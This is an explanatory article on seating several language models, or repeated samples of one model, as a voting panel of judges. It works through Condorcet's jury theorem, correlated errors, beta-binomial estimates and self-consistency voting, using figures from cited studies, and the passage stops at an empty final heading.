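# Panels of different language models and repeated sampling from one model as judges

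## Language models as judges, and two ways to seat several of them

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A court that wants nine votes from language models on a case can ask one model nine times or ask nine different models once each. The two methods correct different mistakes. Nine runs of one model even out random errors in single runs, but they cannot correct an error that the model makes on every run. Nine different models may err on different cases and so outvote one another's errors, but they may also err on the same cases, since they learn from overlapping text by similar methods.

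The choice matters most where nobody can look up the right answer afterwards, as when a court rules on a constitution or an organisation's charter. Most of the experiments use questions with known answers, and most of the recent ones appear in preprints, which researchers release before peer review. Applying these results to a court takes some care, and the first step is to define a single vote.

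### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge is a language model asked to assess something, such as an answer, an argument or a case, and return a verdict or a score. Much of the practice comes from testing other models. *GPBam* (2026), a collection of German public-law exam problems, is a typical example. Two legally sound essays can differ completely in wording, so a simple program can't mark them by matching text, and marking by legal experts is expensive. *GPBam* therefore uses three model judges from three developers, each given the essay, the case and a reference solution.

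A model judging a legal dispute gets similar input. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt (the text that goes into the model) contains the facts, the central legal issue, the arguments of two opposing advocates in random order, and an instruction to decide as a court in the relevant jurisdiction would. The advocates are also language models. The paper tests 20 models or set-ups, including the same model with larger and smaller reasoning budgets.

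The verdict depends on more than the model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a pipeline that also includes the prompt, the settings that govern how the model generates text, and the parser, a small program that extracts the verdict from the reply. Any of these can change the outcome. In one of the paper's own experiments, the software counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for option A, and because the researchers kept no log of such failures, they cannot tell how often it happened. A court would also need a rule for unreadable votes, written down beforehand.

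The same model can return different verdicts to the same prompt because its software draws each reply partly at random. A language model writes piece by piece, a piece being a word or part of one. At each step it gives every candidate $i$ for the next piece a raw score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how closely the draw follows the highest score:

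$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at $T = 1$ the word "affirm" has a probability of 70% and "reverse" has 30%. Nine runs will split about six to three on average. At $T = 0.7$ the probability of "affirm" rises to 77%, and at $T = 0.1$ "reverse" comes up about once in 4,800 draws. Verdicts can vary more when a judge writes out its reasons first, because the software draws every word of the reasons in the same way, and a different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

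A low temperature makes a verdict repeatable, which is why Yang and colleagues ran their single judges at 0.1, but it does not make the verdict correct. If "reverse" was the correct ruling in the example, the low temperature has turned a frequent mistake into a near-certain one. A verdict that is repeatable on one prompt may also depend on something other than the merits of the answers. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers being compared, MiniMax-M2.7, one of their stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

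### What counts as a right answer

Experimenters measure a judge's accuracy against reference answers, which are the answers that count as correct in the experiment. These are often the majority view of human annotators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions with 100 human answers each. Most of the questions ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer is the label that the most people chose. On some questions the people were unanimous, and on others they split almost evenly three ways. If 45 people chose one label and 40 another, a model judge that picks the second label scores zero on that question, the same as if it had picked a label nobody chose.

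Legal experiments often use a real court's decision as the reference. In *Agents on the Bench*, Jiang and Yang (2024) tested their system on predicting prison terms in 500 Chinese criminal cases. Chinese law allows three to ten years for the less severe forms of intentional homicide. If the court gave seven years, a prediction of five counts as wrong even though both terms are lawful, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the sentence one court chose.

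A panel's measured accuracy can depend on which verdict counts as correct. In October 2025, Joseph Kennedy, a professor at UNC School of Law, had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok serve as the jury in a mock trial there. The fictional robbery case was modelled on one he had defended. After several rounds of deliberation, all three models voted to acquit, whereas the judge in the real case had convicted and an appeals court had upheld the conviction. If the conviction is the reference answer, all three models were wrong, but Kennedy, as the former defence lawyer, might well count them as right. Disputes over a founding text usually lack an agreed reference answer too, so accuracy figures from the experiments apply only by analogy to a court that decides such disputes.

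### One-model panels and mixed panels

A panel combines several votes from model judges into one decision, and each voter is a member. In a one-model panel, every vote is a fresh sample from the same model. In a mixed panel, the votes come from different models, usually from different developers. A one-model panel that returns the most frequent answer is close to self-consistency, which researchers first used to improve models' own answers. Mixed panels owe much of their popularity to a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues, which proposed replacing one large judge with juries of smaller, varied models.

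Panels usually combine votes by majority, so the verdict with more than half the votes wins. An odd number of members prevents ties when there are two possible verdicts, but not when there are three. Even with nine judges, Kohli had to break ties on up to 1.1% of the three-way questions. When members return scores, a panel can take the median, as *GPBam* does to limit the influence of one unusually harsh or lenient judge. For an odd number of yes-or-no votes, coded as ones and zeros, the median is the same as the majority verdict.

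One-model panels and mixed panels need different temperature settings. At a temperature near zero, a model that gets the same case nine times will return much the same reply each time, so the other eight votes add almost no information. Yang and colleagues therefore sampled their one-model panels at 0.7. They ran the members of their mixed panels at 0.1, so that any difference between votes would come from the models and not from random sampling.

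The natural alternative to a panel is its most accurate member on the task. Identifying that member requires reference answers, and the best judge varies between datasets. Among Kohli's nine judges, Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on one set of sentence pairs, at 71.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on another, at 84.2%. Yang and colleagues found that a different judge was best on each of three sets of comparisons. Without reference answers, one has to guess which model is best or use several.

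Choosing one model as judge can amount to choosing the result. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real disputes between a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange and its customers, with identical instructions for each model. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to what human jurors had decided. The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, agreed with its predecessor on 88 of the 99, and ten of the eleven changes favoured the company. Sampling any one of these models nine times would mostly reproduce its leaning. The article recommends a "tribunal" of several models to average out such leanings. However, it reports no trial of a mixed panel, and its authors have a motive for proposing one because they work for or help run Kleros, a crowd-sourced dispute resolution company. The difference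 between 3 and 14 still shows that the choice of model affected the rulings, even without knowing which customers deserved to win.

Researchers have simulated courts with several judges. Jiang and Yang built a bench of one professional and two lay judges, each a language model with a prompt for its role. The judges propose sentences separately and then deliberate. *SAMVAD* (2025) simulates an Indian bench in a similar way, and *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) surveys both alongside other simulations of legal proceedings. Darmon and Reed's *Courts for AI Constitutions* (2026) comes closest to proposing a court for a founding text. They want five to seven human staff to interpret the document in which an AI developer sets out how its model should behave, with models only sifting the incoming cases.

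### Condorcet's theorem

The argument for more votes goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how the reliability of a majority depends on the number of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem needs two assumptions:

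- **Independence.** Whether one voter is right carries no information about whether another is.
- **Competence.** Every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is greater than one half.

Under these assumptions the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of voters $n$ grows, and it approaches 1. For any particular $n$ it is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

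If three voters are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and with nine such voters it is right 90.1% of the time.

| Accuracy of each voter | 3 independent votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
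| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

In the bottom row, each voter is wrong more often than right, so the majority is wrong even more often, and each extra pair of votes makes it worse. In the middle row, each voter is only slightly better than chance, so the majority's accuracy improves slowly as votes are added.

An experimenter can check each panel member's competence separately, but independence is a property of the whole panel and is easy to assume by mistake. Voters who never speak to each other can still be right or wrong together because of common influences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances. One juror's error makes it more likely that the evidence was misleading, and so that the others erred too. Every member of an AI panel reads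 the same prompt, so a slanted summary of the facts reaches all nine. The members of a one-model panel also share everything the model learned in training.

Deliberation links the members directly, because each reads the others' arguments before the final vote. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking*, a reply to the legal scholar Saul Levmore, argues that the theorem has little if any role where judges deliberate and expect their rulings to set precedent. It finds the theorem more useful for rulings that later courts will not treat as binding, such as those of trial courts. A court for a founding text would certainly set precedent, but its designers could still have the members vote separately, and to that extent the theorem's arithmetic applies.

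Repeated samples from one model are independent given the case, but not over all cases, because the model finds some cases easier than others. Suppose a model is right in 90% of samples on six cases out of ten, and in 40% of samples on the other four. Its average accuracy is 70%, the same as in the top row of the table. A majority vote of nine samples is right 99.9% of the time on the easy cases, but only 26.7% of the time on the hard ones. Over all the cases the panel is right 70.6% of the time, a gain of about half a percentage point over a single sample, compared with the gain of twenty points that the theorem gives for independent votes.

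Nine different models, each 90% accurate on its easy cases and 40% accurate on its hard ones, would reach 90.1% by majority vote if each model's hard cases were independent of the others'. If the same four cases in ten were hard for all of them, they would reach 70.6%, the same as nine samples from a single model. A real mixed panel can score anywhere between the two, depending on how much its members' hard cases overlap.

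## What a majority vote is worth when the voters share errors

Statisticians express the overlap between the members' hard cases as a correlation between their errors. Estimating how often the majority will be right requires this correlation, the members' average accuracy, and an assumption about how the errors group. Different assumptions can change the estimate by many percentage points.

### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

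Write down a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right. If two judges are wrong on shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the questions, and both are wrong on a share $q_{12}$, their error correlation is the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{q_{12} - q_1 q_2}{\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}}$$

The numerator is the rate at which the judges err together, minus the rate expected if their errors were independent. The denominator rescales this difference so that two judges with the same error rate who always err together have a phi of 1.

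Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of questions would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent. If their errors correlate with a phi of 0.391, both are wrong on 17.2%, and the second judge errs on 57% of the questions the first gets wrong, instead of 30%.

The figure of 0.391 is the average that Kohli found over the 36 possible pairs among nine judges from seven developers. To express it as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If a single vote has variance $v$, the average of $n$ independent votes has variance $v/n$. Correlation adds a term for every pair of votes, so the variance becomes

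$$\frac{v}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)\bar\phi\right)$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the mean correlation. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have this same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges would provide 1.95, and a hundred would provide 2.52. The number stays below 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges join.

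The formula works best when all pairs are about equally correlated, but Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. As a check that doesn't require equal correlations, Kohli divided nine by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures how much of the variation in the nine votes a single common pattern can explain. The result was 2.16.

### Why the count does not give the accuracy

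The effective number of votes measures how much the panel's average vote varies. The verdict depends only on whether that average is above or below one half, which the variance alone doesn't determine. Kohli's nine judges had 2.18 effective votes when they classified sentence pairs, and their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. They had 1.99 effective votes when they chose the better of two answers, but their majority was right on 92.7% of those comparisons.

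Treating the panel as two independent voters doesn't help. If two independent voters are each right 70% of the time, both are right on 49% of questions and they split on 42%. Breaking the splits by coin toss adds 21 points, for a total of 70%, the same as one voter alone.

Even the members' accuracy and the correlation between every pair don't fix the accuracy of the majority. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, worked out the range for three voters who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair:

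| Voters who are right | Share of cases, worst arrangement | Share of cases, best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 55% | 45% |
| Exactly two | 15% | 45% |
| Exactly one | 30% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 10% |
| **Majority right** | **70%** | **90%** |

Three independent voters would reach 84.4% accuracy by majority vote. In the best arrangement, voters err either alone or all together. The other two voters outvote a single error, and when all three err together, their three mistakes lose only one case. In the worst arrangement, most errors come in pairs, which is just enough to carry the vote, and the panel does worse than any one of its members. Kaniovski also found a family of arrangements in which correlation has no effect on a simple majority of equally accurate voters. Predicting a panel's accuracy therefore requires a further assumption about how the errors group.

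### A separate success rate for every question

The usual assumption is the beta-binomial model. Each question has its own success rate $\theta$, the chance that any one vote on it will be right, and given that rate the votes are independent. Easy questions have rates near 1 and misleading ones have rates near 0. Across questions, the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With average accuracy $p$ and error correlation $\rho$, Yang and colleagues set it as follows (in a different notation):

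$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}\big(pc,\ (1-p)c\big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

With this choice of $c$, any two votes on the same question have correlation $\rho$. The votes are independent given the question's success rate, so their covariance is the variance of that rate, which for the beta distribution is $p(1-p)/(c+1) = p(1-p)\rho$. Dividing by the variance of a single vote, $p(1-p)$, gives $\rho$. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $c$ is close to 0 and nearly every question has a success rate near 0 or 1. When $\rho$ is close to 0, every question has a success rate near $p$, and this approaches Condorcet's model.

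The probability that exactly $k$ of $n$ votes are right is then

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{B\big(k + pc,\ n-k+(1-p)c\big)}{B\big(pc,\ (1-p)c\big)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard function that spreadsheets can calculate. Adding up $P(k)$ for every $k$ above half of $n$ gives the accuracy of the majority.

For nine votes with an average accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.39, $c$ is 1.564 and the two parameters are 1.095 and 0.469. The probabilities of five, six, seven, eight and nine right votes are 7.5%, 8.7%, 10.8%, 14.8% and 31.9%, which add up to 73.7%, compared with 90.1% for independent votes. The same calculation for other panels of 70% voters gives:

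| Error correlation | Effective votes among nine | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 3.46 | 74.5% | 76.5% | 78.4% | 81.8% |
| 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

At a correlation of 0.39, adding eight votes to the first raises accuracy by 3.7 points, and any number of further votes would add at most about one more point. At 0.95, about the correlation Yang and colleagues measured for some one-model panels, extra votes add almost nothing.

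The beta-binomial model fits panels of repeated samples from one language model well. On two sets of comparisons, its predictions missed the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 0.8 and 0.4 points, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 points for predictions that assumed independent votes. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlations from the panels' own votes, so these results show that the model describes how repeated samples err together, but they are weaker evidence that it can forecast a panel's accuracy on new material.

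The beta-binomial model also comes close for Kohli's mixed panel. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, with a correlation of 0.391. From those figures the model predicts 70.9% accuracy for the panel, which scored 72.0%. Part of the difference may come from the three possible labels, since the right label can win with only four votes if the other five split three to two. Kohli's simulation of independent voting predicted about 94%.

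That simulation already made some allowance for hard questions. Kohli sorted the questions into three levels by how much the human annotators had disagreed and gave each judge a separate error pattern at each level. This explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap between the prediction and the result. So the questions that language models get wrong together are mostly not just the ones that divide people. If the same holds for legal disputes, a court can't rely on disagreement among lawyers to identify the cases its panel is likely to get wrong.

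### What a unanimous or a narrow verdict tells an observer

A court that publishes its vote count invites people to read something into it, and correlation changes what they should read. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the chance that a unanimous panel is right if its $n$ members are independent and equally accurate:

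$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^n}$$

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is correct 99.95% of the time. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.39, it is correct only 88.9% of the time. The correlated panel is also unanimous on 36% of questions, compared with 4% for the independent panel, so it looks more certain even though its unanimous verdicts are less reliable. In Kohli's panel, which behaved similarly, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those.

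A five-to-four verdict from independent members is right 70% of the time, the same as a single vote, because the other eight votes cancel out. In the correlated model, it is right 53% of the time. Narrow splits occur mostly on questions whose success rate is near one half, so a narrow split is a sign that the question is hard.

A panel can work well even when its members disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent members who are each right 90% of the time, at least two members will be on each side in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. If members of ordinary accuracy almost never split, they are more likely to share errors. But the questions may just be easy, so Sasahara and colleagues would adjust for difficulty and unequal accuracy before attributing the agreement to dependence.

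### When every member gives the same wrong answer

The most troublesome outcome for a panel is a unanimous wrong verdict, because nothing in the vote reveals the error. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives the probability of this outcome from the beta-binomial model and the chance, $w$, that a wrong answer is the one other mistaken members also tend to give.

The first step is the probability that all $n$ members are wrong. The first member is wrong with probability $1-p$. Its error is evidence that the question is a hard one, so the second member is more likely to be wrong than usual, and the third more likely still. In the beta-binomial model, after $j$ wrong votes and no right ones, the next vote is wrong with probability $\frac{(1-p)c + j}{c + j}$. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the chance that everyone is wrong. For the verdict to be unanimous, all $n$ wrong members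 must also land on the common wrong answer, which happens with probability $w^n$:

$$P(\text{unanimous and wrong}) = w^n \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{(1-p)c + j}{c + j}$$

If four members each have an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.47, the average that Liu measured among models from different developers, then $c$ is 1.128. The first member is wrong on 30% of questions. The second is wrong on 62.9% of those, the third on 74.8% of the questions the first two get wrong, and the fourth on 80.9% of the questions the first three get wrong. All four are therefore wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 0.8% if they were independent. If a wrong answer has an even chance of being the common one, $w^4$ is one sixteenth, and the panel is unanimously wrong on about 0.7% of questions. If $w$ is 1, it is unanimously wrong on 11.4%.

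On a yes-or-no question, $w$ is always 1, because there is only one wrong answer and so all wrong votes are the same. Courts face such questions when they decide whether a rule breaches their founding text, or whether to affirm or reverse a ruling. When a panel solves mathematics problems, $w$ can be below 1, because wrong calculations can produce many different results.

A majority vote also works better when wrong votes are scattered over different answers. The nine members with 70% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.39 would be right 91.3% of the time if no two of them ever made the same mistake, because two right votes would then be enough to win. On a yes-or-no question, where all wrong votes agree, the same members reach 73.7%. A mixed panel's success on open-ended problems may therefore overstate how well it would do when judging yes-or-no questions, even if its members were just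 as accurate and their errors just as correlated.

Kohli's three-label questions fall between these cases. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but they all chose the same wrong label on only 29 of these. With two labels, the panel would have been unanimous on all 51.

The formula assumes a single common wrong answer, but some tests have several. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question, Liu's formula predicted that four models would be unanimously wrong on 41.1% of questions, but the measured share was 14.3% because wrong votes had gathered on several popular options. When Liu gave each of these its own chance $w_i$ and replaced $w^n$ with the sum of the $w_i^n$, the prediction fell to 15.5%. The refinement did less well on a set of olympiad problems, where it predicted 2.2% and the panel was unanimously wrong on 4.0%. Yes-or-no questions avoid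 this difficulty because they have only one wrong answer.

Liu estimates that a few hundred questions with reference answers are enough to measure the average accuracy and the correlation that the formula needs, and warns that a panel needs a fresh sample in each new field. Without such answers, a court's designers could put plausible values into the formula and see the result, but they could not measure how often their own court is unanimously wrong.

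### Ladha's theorem

Political scientists took up correlated votes long before language models existed. Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the next year, extended Condorcet's theorem to voters who influence one another or rely on the same information. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state the result as a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy of the majority:

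$$P_n \geq \frac{d^2}{d^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad d = n\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the expected number of correct votes minus half the panel size, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the number of correct votes. If all $n$ members have the same accuracy $p$ and each pair has the same correlation $\rho$, then $\sigma^2 = np(1-p)\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$. The factor $1+(n-1)\rho$ also appears in the effective number of votes. The guarantee needs only pairwise correlations, so it holds however the errors group.

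Because the theorem is so general, its guarantee is low. For nine independent votes at 70%, $d$ is 1.8 and $\sigma^2$ is 1.89, so the theorem guarantees a majority accuracy of only 63.2%, while the true accuracy is 90.1%. At a correlation of 0.39, $\sigma^2$ rises to 7.79 and the guarantee falls to 29.4%. Adding more votes at the same correlation never raises it above 32.8%. The correlation would have to be below about 0.08 for the theorem to guarantee that even an enormous panel beats one 70% voter.

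The theorem is more useful when the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the group grows, because the guarantee then rises to 100%. Later work widened the conditions. *Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Peleg and Zamir, 2008) covers both unequal accuracy and Ladha's correlated votes. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule leads a large population to the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small. A nation of voters might meet that condition, since most of them never influence one another, but a panel of language models probably would not if each new member's errors are about as correlated with the others' as theirs already are with each other.

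Negatively correlated errors make a majority vote more accurate. In an arrangement that Arrhenius and Markström describe, with nine voters, exactly five are right each time, and every group of five is equally likely to be the one that is right. Each voter is right only 56% of the time, but the majority is never wrong. Every pair of Kohli's judges had positively correlated errors, with a phi of at least 0.16.

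### When another vote lowers accuracy

Condorcet's theorem has extra votes always helping a competent panel. With correlated votes they can do harm, and Kaniovski gives a case simple enough to check by hand. Compare one voter with three. All have the same accuracy $p$, which is above one half, each pair has the same correlation $\rho$, and the three votes have no further dependence beyond what the pairs produce. The gain from the two extra votes is

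$$P_3 - p = p(1-p)(2p-1)(1-3\rho)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, which happens when the correlation is above one third. At 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.39, three voters reach 68.6%, which is worse than one voter alone. The beta-binomial model gives 72.2% for the same accuracy and correlation because all three voters are wrong together more often, so the same number of errors produces fewer wrong verdicts.

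Kaniovski finds more generally that enlarging a positively correlated panel can lower its accuracy up to a certain size and raises it beyond that. This result applies narrowly because it assumes that votes depend on each other only in pairs, which in larger panels is mathematically possible only at low correlations. For nine voters who are each right 70% of the time, the correlation can be at most about 0.22, well below what Kohli measured. In another paper, Kaniovski and a co-author conclude that a panel is always less accurate than a single juror if a correct verdict requires unanimity.

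The assumption that each question has its own success rate goes back to another paper by Ladha, from 1993. As *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains, that paper treats interchangeable voters as independent once a hidden success rate is known. Ladha found that the majority still beats a single voter under broad conditions, by a margin that shrinks as the correlation between their votes rises. Extra votes help only on questions with a success rate above one half, so as a panel grows without limit, its majority ends up right on exactly those questions. If the share of such questions is smaller than the members' average accuracy, a large enough panel will do worse than one member.

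The beta-binomial model rules this out for members who are right more than half the time on average, because in its curves the gains on easier questions always outweigh the losses on harder ones. That is a consequence of the assumed curve, and real panels need not follow it. An earlier example was a model that is right in 90% of samples on six cases out of ten and in 40% on the four hard ones. Its error correlation is 0.29, for which the beta-binomial model predicts 75.9% from nine votes. The actual figure is 70.6%, and more votes make things worse:

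| Votes | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% |
| 5 | 72.2% |
| 9 | 70.6% |
| 25 | 66.2% |
| Unlimited | 60.0% |

All the losses come from the hard cases, where a majority of 25 samples is right only 15% of the time. If a model is slightly more likely to choose the wrong reading of a contested clause than the right one, a majority vote over many of its samples will almost certainly be wrong.

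## Voting over repeated samples from one model

A one-model panel is easy to set up because it needs only one prompt, one model and a program that counts answers. The method comes from research on school arithmetic, where it produced large gains. Its results on harder questions are weaker but more relevant to a court.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, wanted models to solve problems more reliably without further training. They started from chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their procedure has three steps:

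1. Give the model the worked examples and the question.
2. Sample many replies at a moderate temperature, so that the reasoning differs from one reply to the next.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply, ignore the reasoning, and return the most frequent answer.

Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring piece of text at every step, so it produces a single chain of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. The weakest model tested, UL2, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

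Voting can beat greedy decoding because many different chains of reasoning lead to the same answer. If $x$ is the question, $r$ a chain of reasoning and $a$ an answer, the probability that a sample ends in $a$ is a sum over all the chains that lead there:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid x)$$

Greedy decoding follows one chain of reasoning and returns its answer. Suppose that this chain reaches a wrong answer because of a mistake, but 60% of sampled chains reach the right one. A vote over many samples then finds the right answer that greedy decoding always misses. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its reply. The best weighting scored 74.1% on GSM8K, almost the same as the unweighted vote.

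The procedure relies on a hypothesis stated by Wang and colleagues, that correct chains of reasoning tend to agree on their final answer more than incorrect ones do. This is plausible in arithmetic, where a slip can produce any number, but less plausible where a question has only a few possible answers. Voting improved PaLM-540B's score by 17.9 points on GSM8K but by 6.3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Greedy decoding already scored 75.3% on StrategyQA, which left less room to improve, but voting also corrected a smaller share of the errors there, about a quarter compared with two fifths on GSM8K.

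Later studies tested the hypothesis on harder questions and on questions with fixed options, and found many wrong answers that recurred across samples. They also examined the practice that had developed of treating agreement among a model's samples as a sign that the answer is right.

### Why the most frequent answer always wins

For a given question, prompt and temperature, a model has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer, and each sample is an independent draw from those probabilities. As the number of samples grows, the share that gives each answer settles at its probability, so the vote almost certainly returns the most probable answer. Voting therefore removes the effect of variation between samples, but it cannot change which answer the model is most likely to give.

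Take a model judge that answers 100 yes-or-no questions of three kinds:

- On 60 easy questions, it is right in 95% of samples.
- On 25 close questions, it is right in 60% of samples.
- On 15 misleading questions, it is right in 20% of samples.

On average, a single sample gets 57 of the easy questions right, 15 of the close ones and 3 of the misleading ones, so it scores 75%. The table shows how many questions a majority vote gets right on average.

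| Votes | Easy (60) | Close (25) | Misleading (15) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 16.2 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| 9 | 60.0 | 18.3 | 0.3 | 78.6 |
| 25 | 60.0 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 81.2 |
| 101 | 60.0 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 84.5 |
| Unlimited | 60.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 85.0 |

Nine independent voters, each with a 75% chance of being right on every question, would reach 95.1% accuracy by majority vote. This judge reaches 78.6% with nine votes, and no number of votes takes it past 85%. Nine votes gain 3.0 questions among the easy ones, nearly the maximum possible, and 3.3 among the close ones, but lose 2.7 among the misleading ones. Getting nearly all the close questions right takes over a hundred votes.

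Voting lowers accuracy on the misleading questions, where the judge is usually wrong. A party whose case involves one of these questions has a 20% chance of the correct ruling from a single sample, a 2% chance from nine votes, and almost none from 25.

The table assumes that samples are independent draws from fixed probabilities. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They measured how strongly a model's samples agreed on its most frequent answer when that answer was wrong. They then simulated the same vote with independent draws, using only how often the model had given each answer to that question in other runs. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For five models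 with published weights (the numbers a model learns in training), it reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

The simulation did less well for GPT-4.1 on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, where it reproduced 59% to 78%. Those samples came from many people who wrote their own prompts, and Zhang and colleagues found that differences between runs could account for the rest. Most wrong majorities can therefore be explained by the model often giving the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues do not identify why it does so.

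Repeated sampling helps very little when a judge gives its verdict without first writing out its reasons. Its most frequent verdict is the word with the highest probability, which a single run at temperature zero already returns. Voting can reveal more than a single run only when the model reasons before giving a verdict, because one chain of reasoning doesn't show which verdict most chains would reach.

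### What voting does for the stability of a verdict

In the example, nine votes raise accuracy by 3.6 points, but they improve repeatability more. Two runs of the single-sample judge on all 100 questions would disagree on 22.5 of them on average, compared with 10.4 for two runs of the nine-vote panel. Some of this stability comes from the misleading questions, where the panel returns the same wrong verdict nearly every time.

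*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much the judgments of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, vary. Each model compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times per pair at a temperature of 1, with the two answers in random order. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good so that the comparisons would be close.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own most frequent verdict on the same pair. The rate was 6% or less for about half the pairs, but above 20% for 28% of them. It reached 56% for one pair, which was possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Two single runs would disagree with each other more often than these rates suggest. If 20% of verdicts differ from the most frequent one and the judge never declares a tie, two runs give different verdicts 32% of the time.

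Yagubyan then calculated how many votes a panel needs to reproduce the verdict that the judge gave most often over all 50 trials:

| Pairs of answers | Votes to match 90% of the time | Votes to match 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable pairs (under 10% against the majority) | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable pairs (10% or more) | 15 | More than 50 |

A single vote matched 86.6% of the time. On unstable questions, 15 votes reached only 90%. The study's abstract can be misread as giving 95% for these questions, because it mentions the 15 votes directly after the 95% figure for all questions.

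Simple probability explains why unstable questions need so many votes. If a judge gives one of two verdicts more often than the other, the number of votes needed for the majority to return that verdict 95% of the time depends on how much more often:

| Share of samples with the more frequent verdict | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | About 67 |
| 55% | About 270 |

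The number of samples needed for a majority vote to reliably return a model's usual verdict grows with the inverse square of the distance between that verdict's probability and one half, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number. Nine samples are enough when the model favours the verdict by about three to one or more. When the split is 60 to 40, a majority of nine returns the less frequent verdict 27% of the time.

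These figures measure whether a panel agrees with the same judge's 50-vote majority. Yagubyan had no human verdicts on these pairs, so the figures don't show whether the judge was right. The study also covers only 29 pairs and two models from one developer.

### Repeated runs at temperature zero

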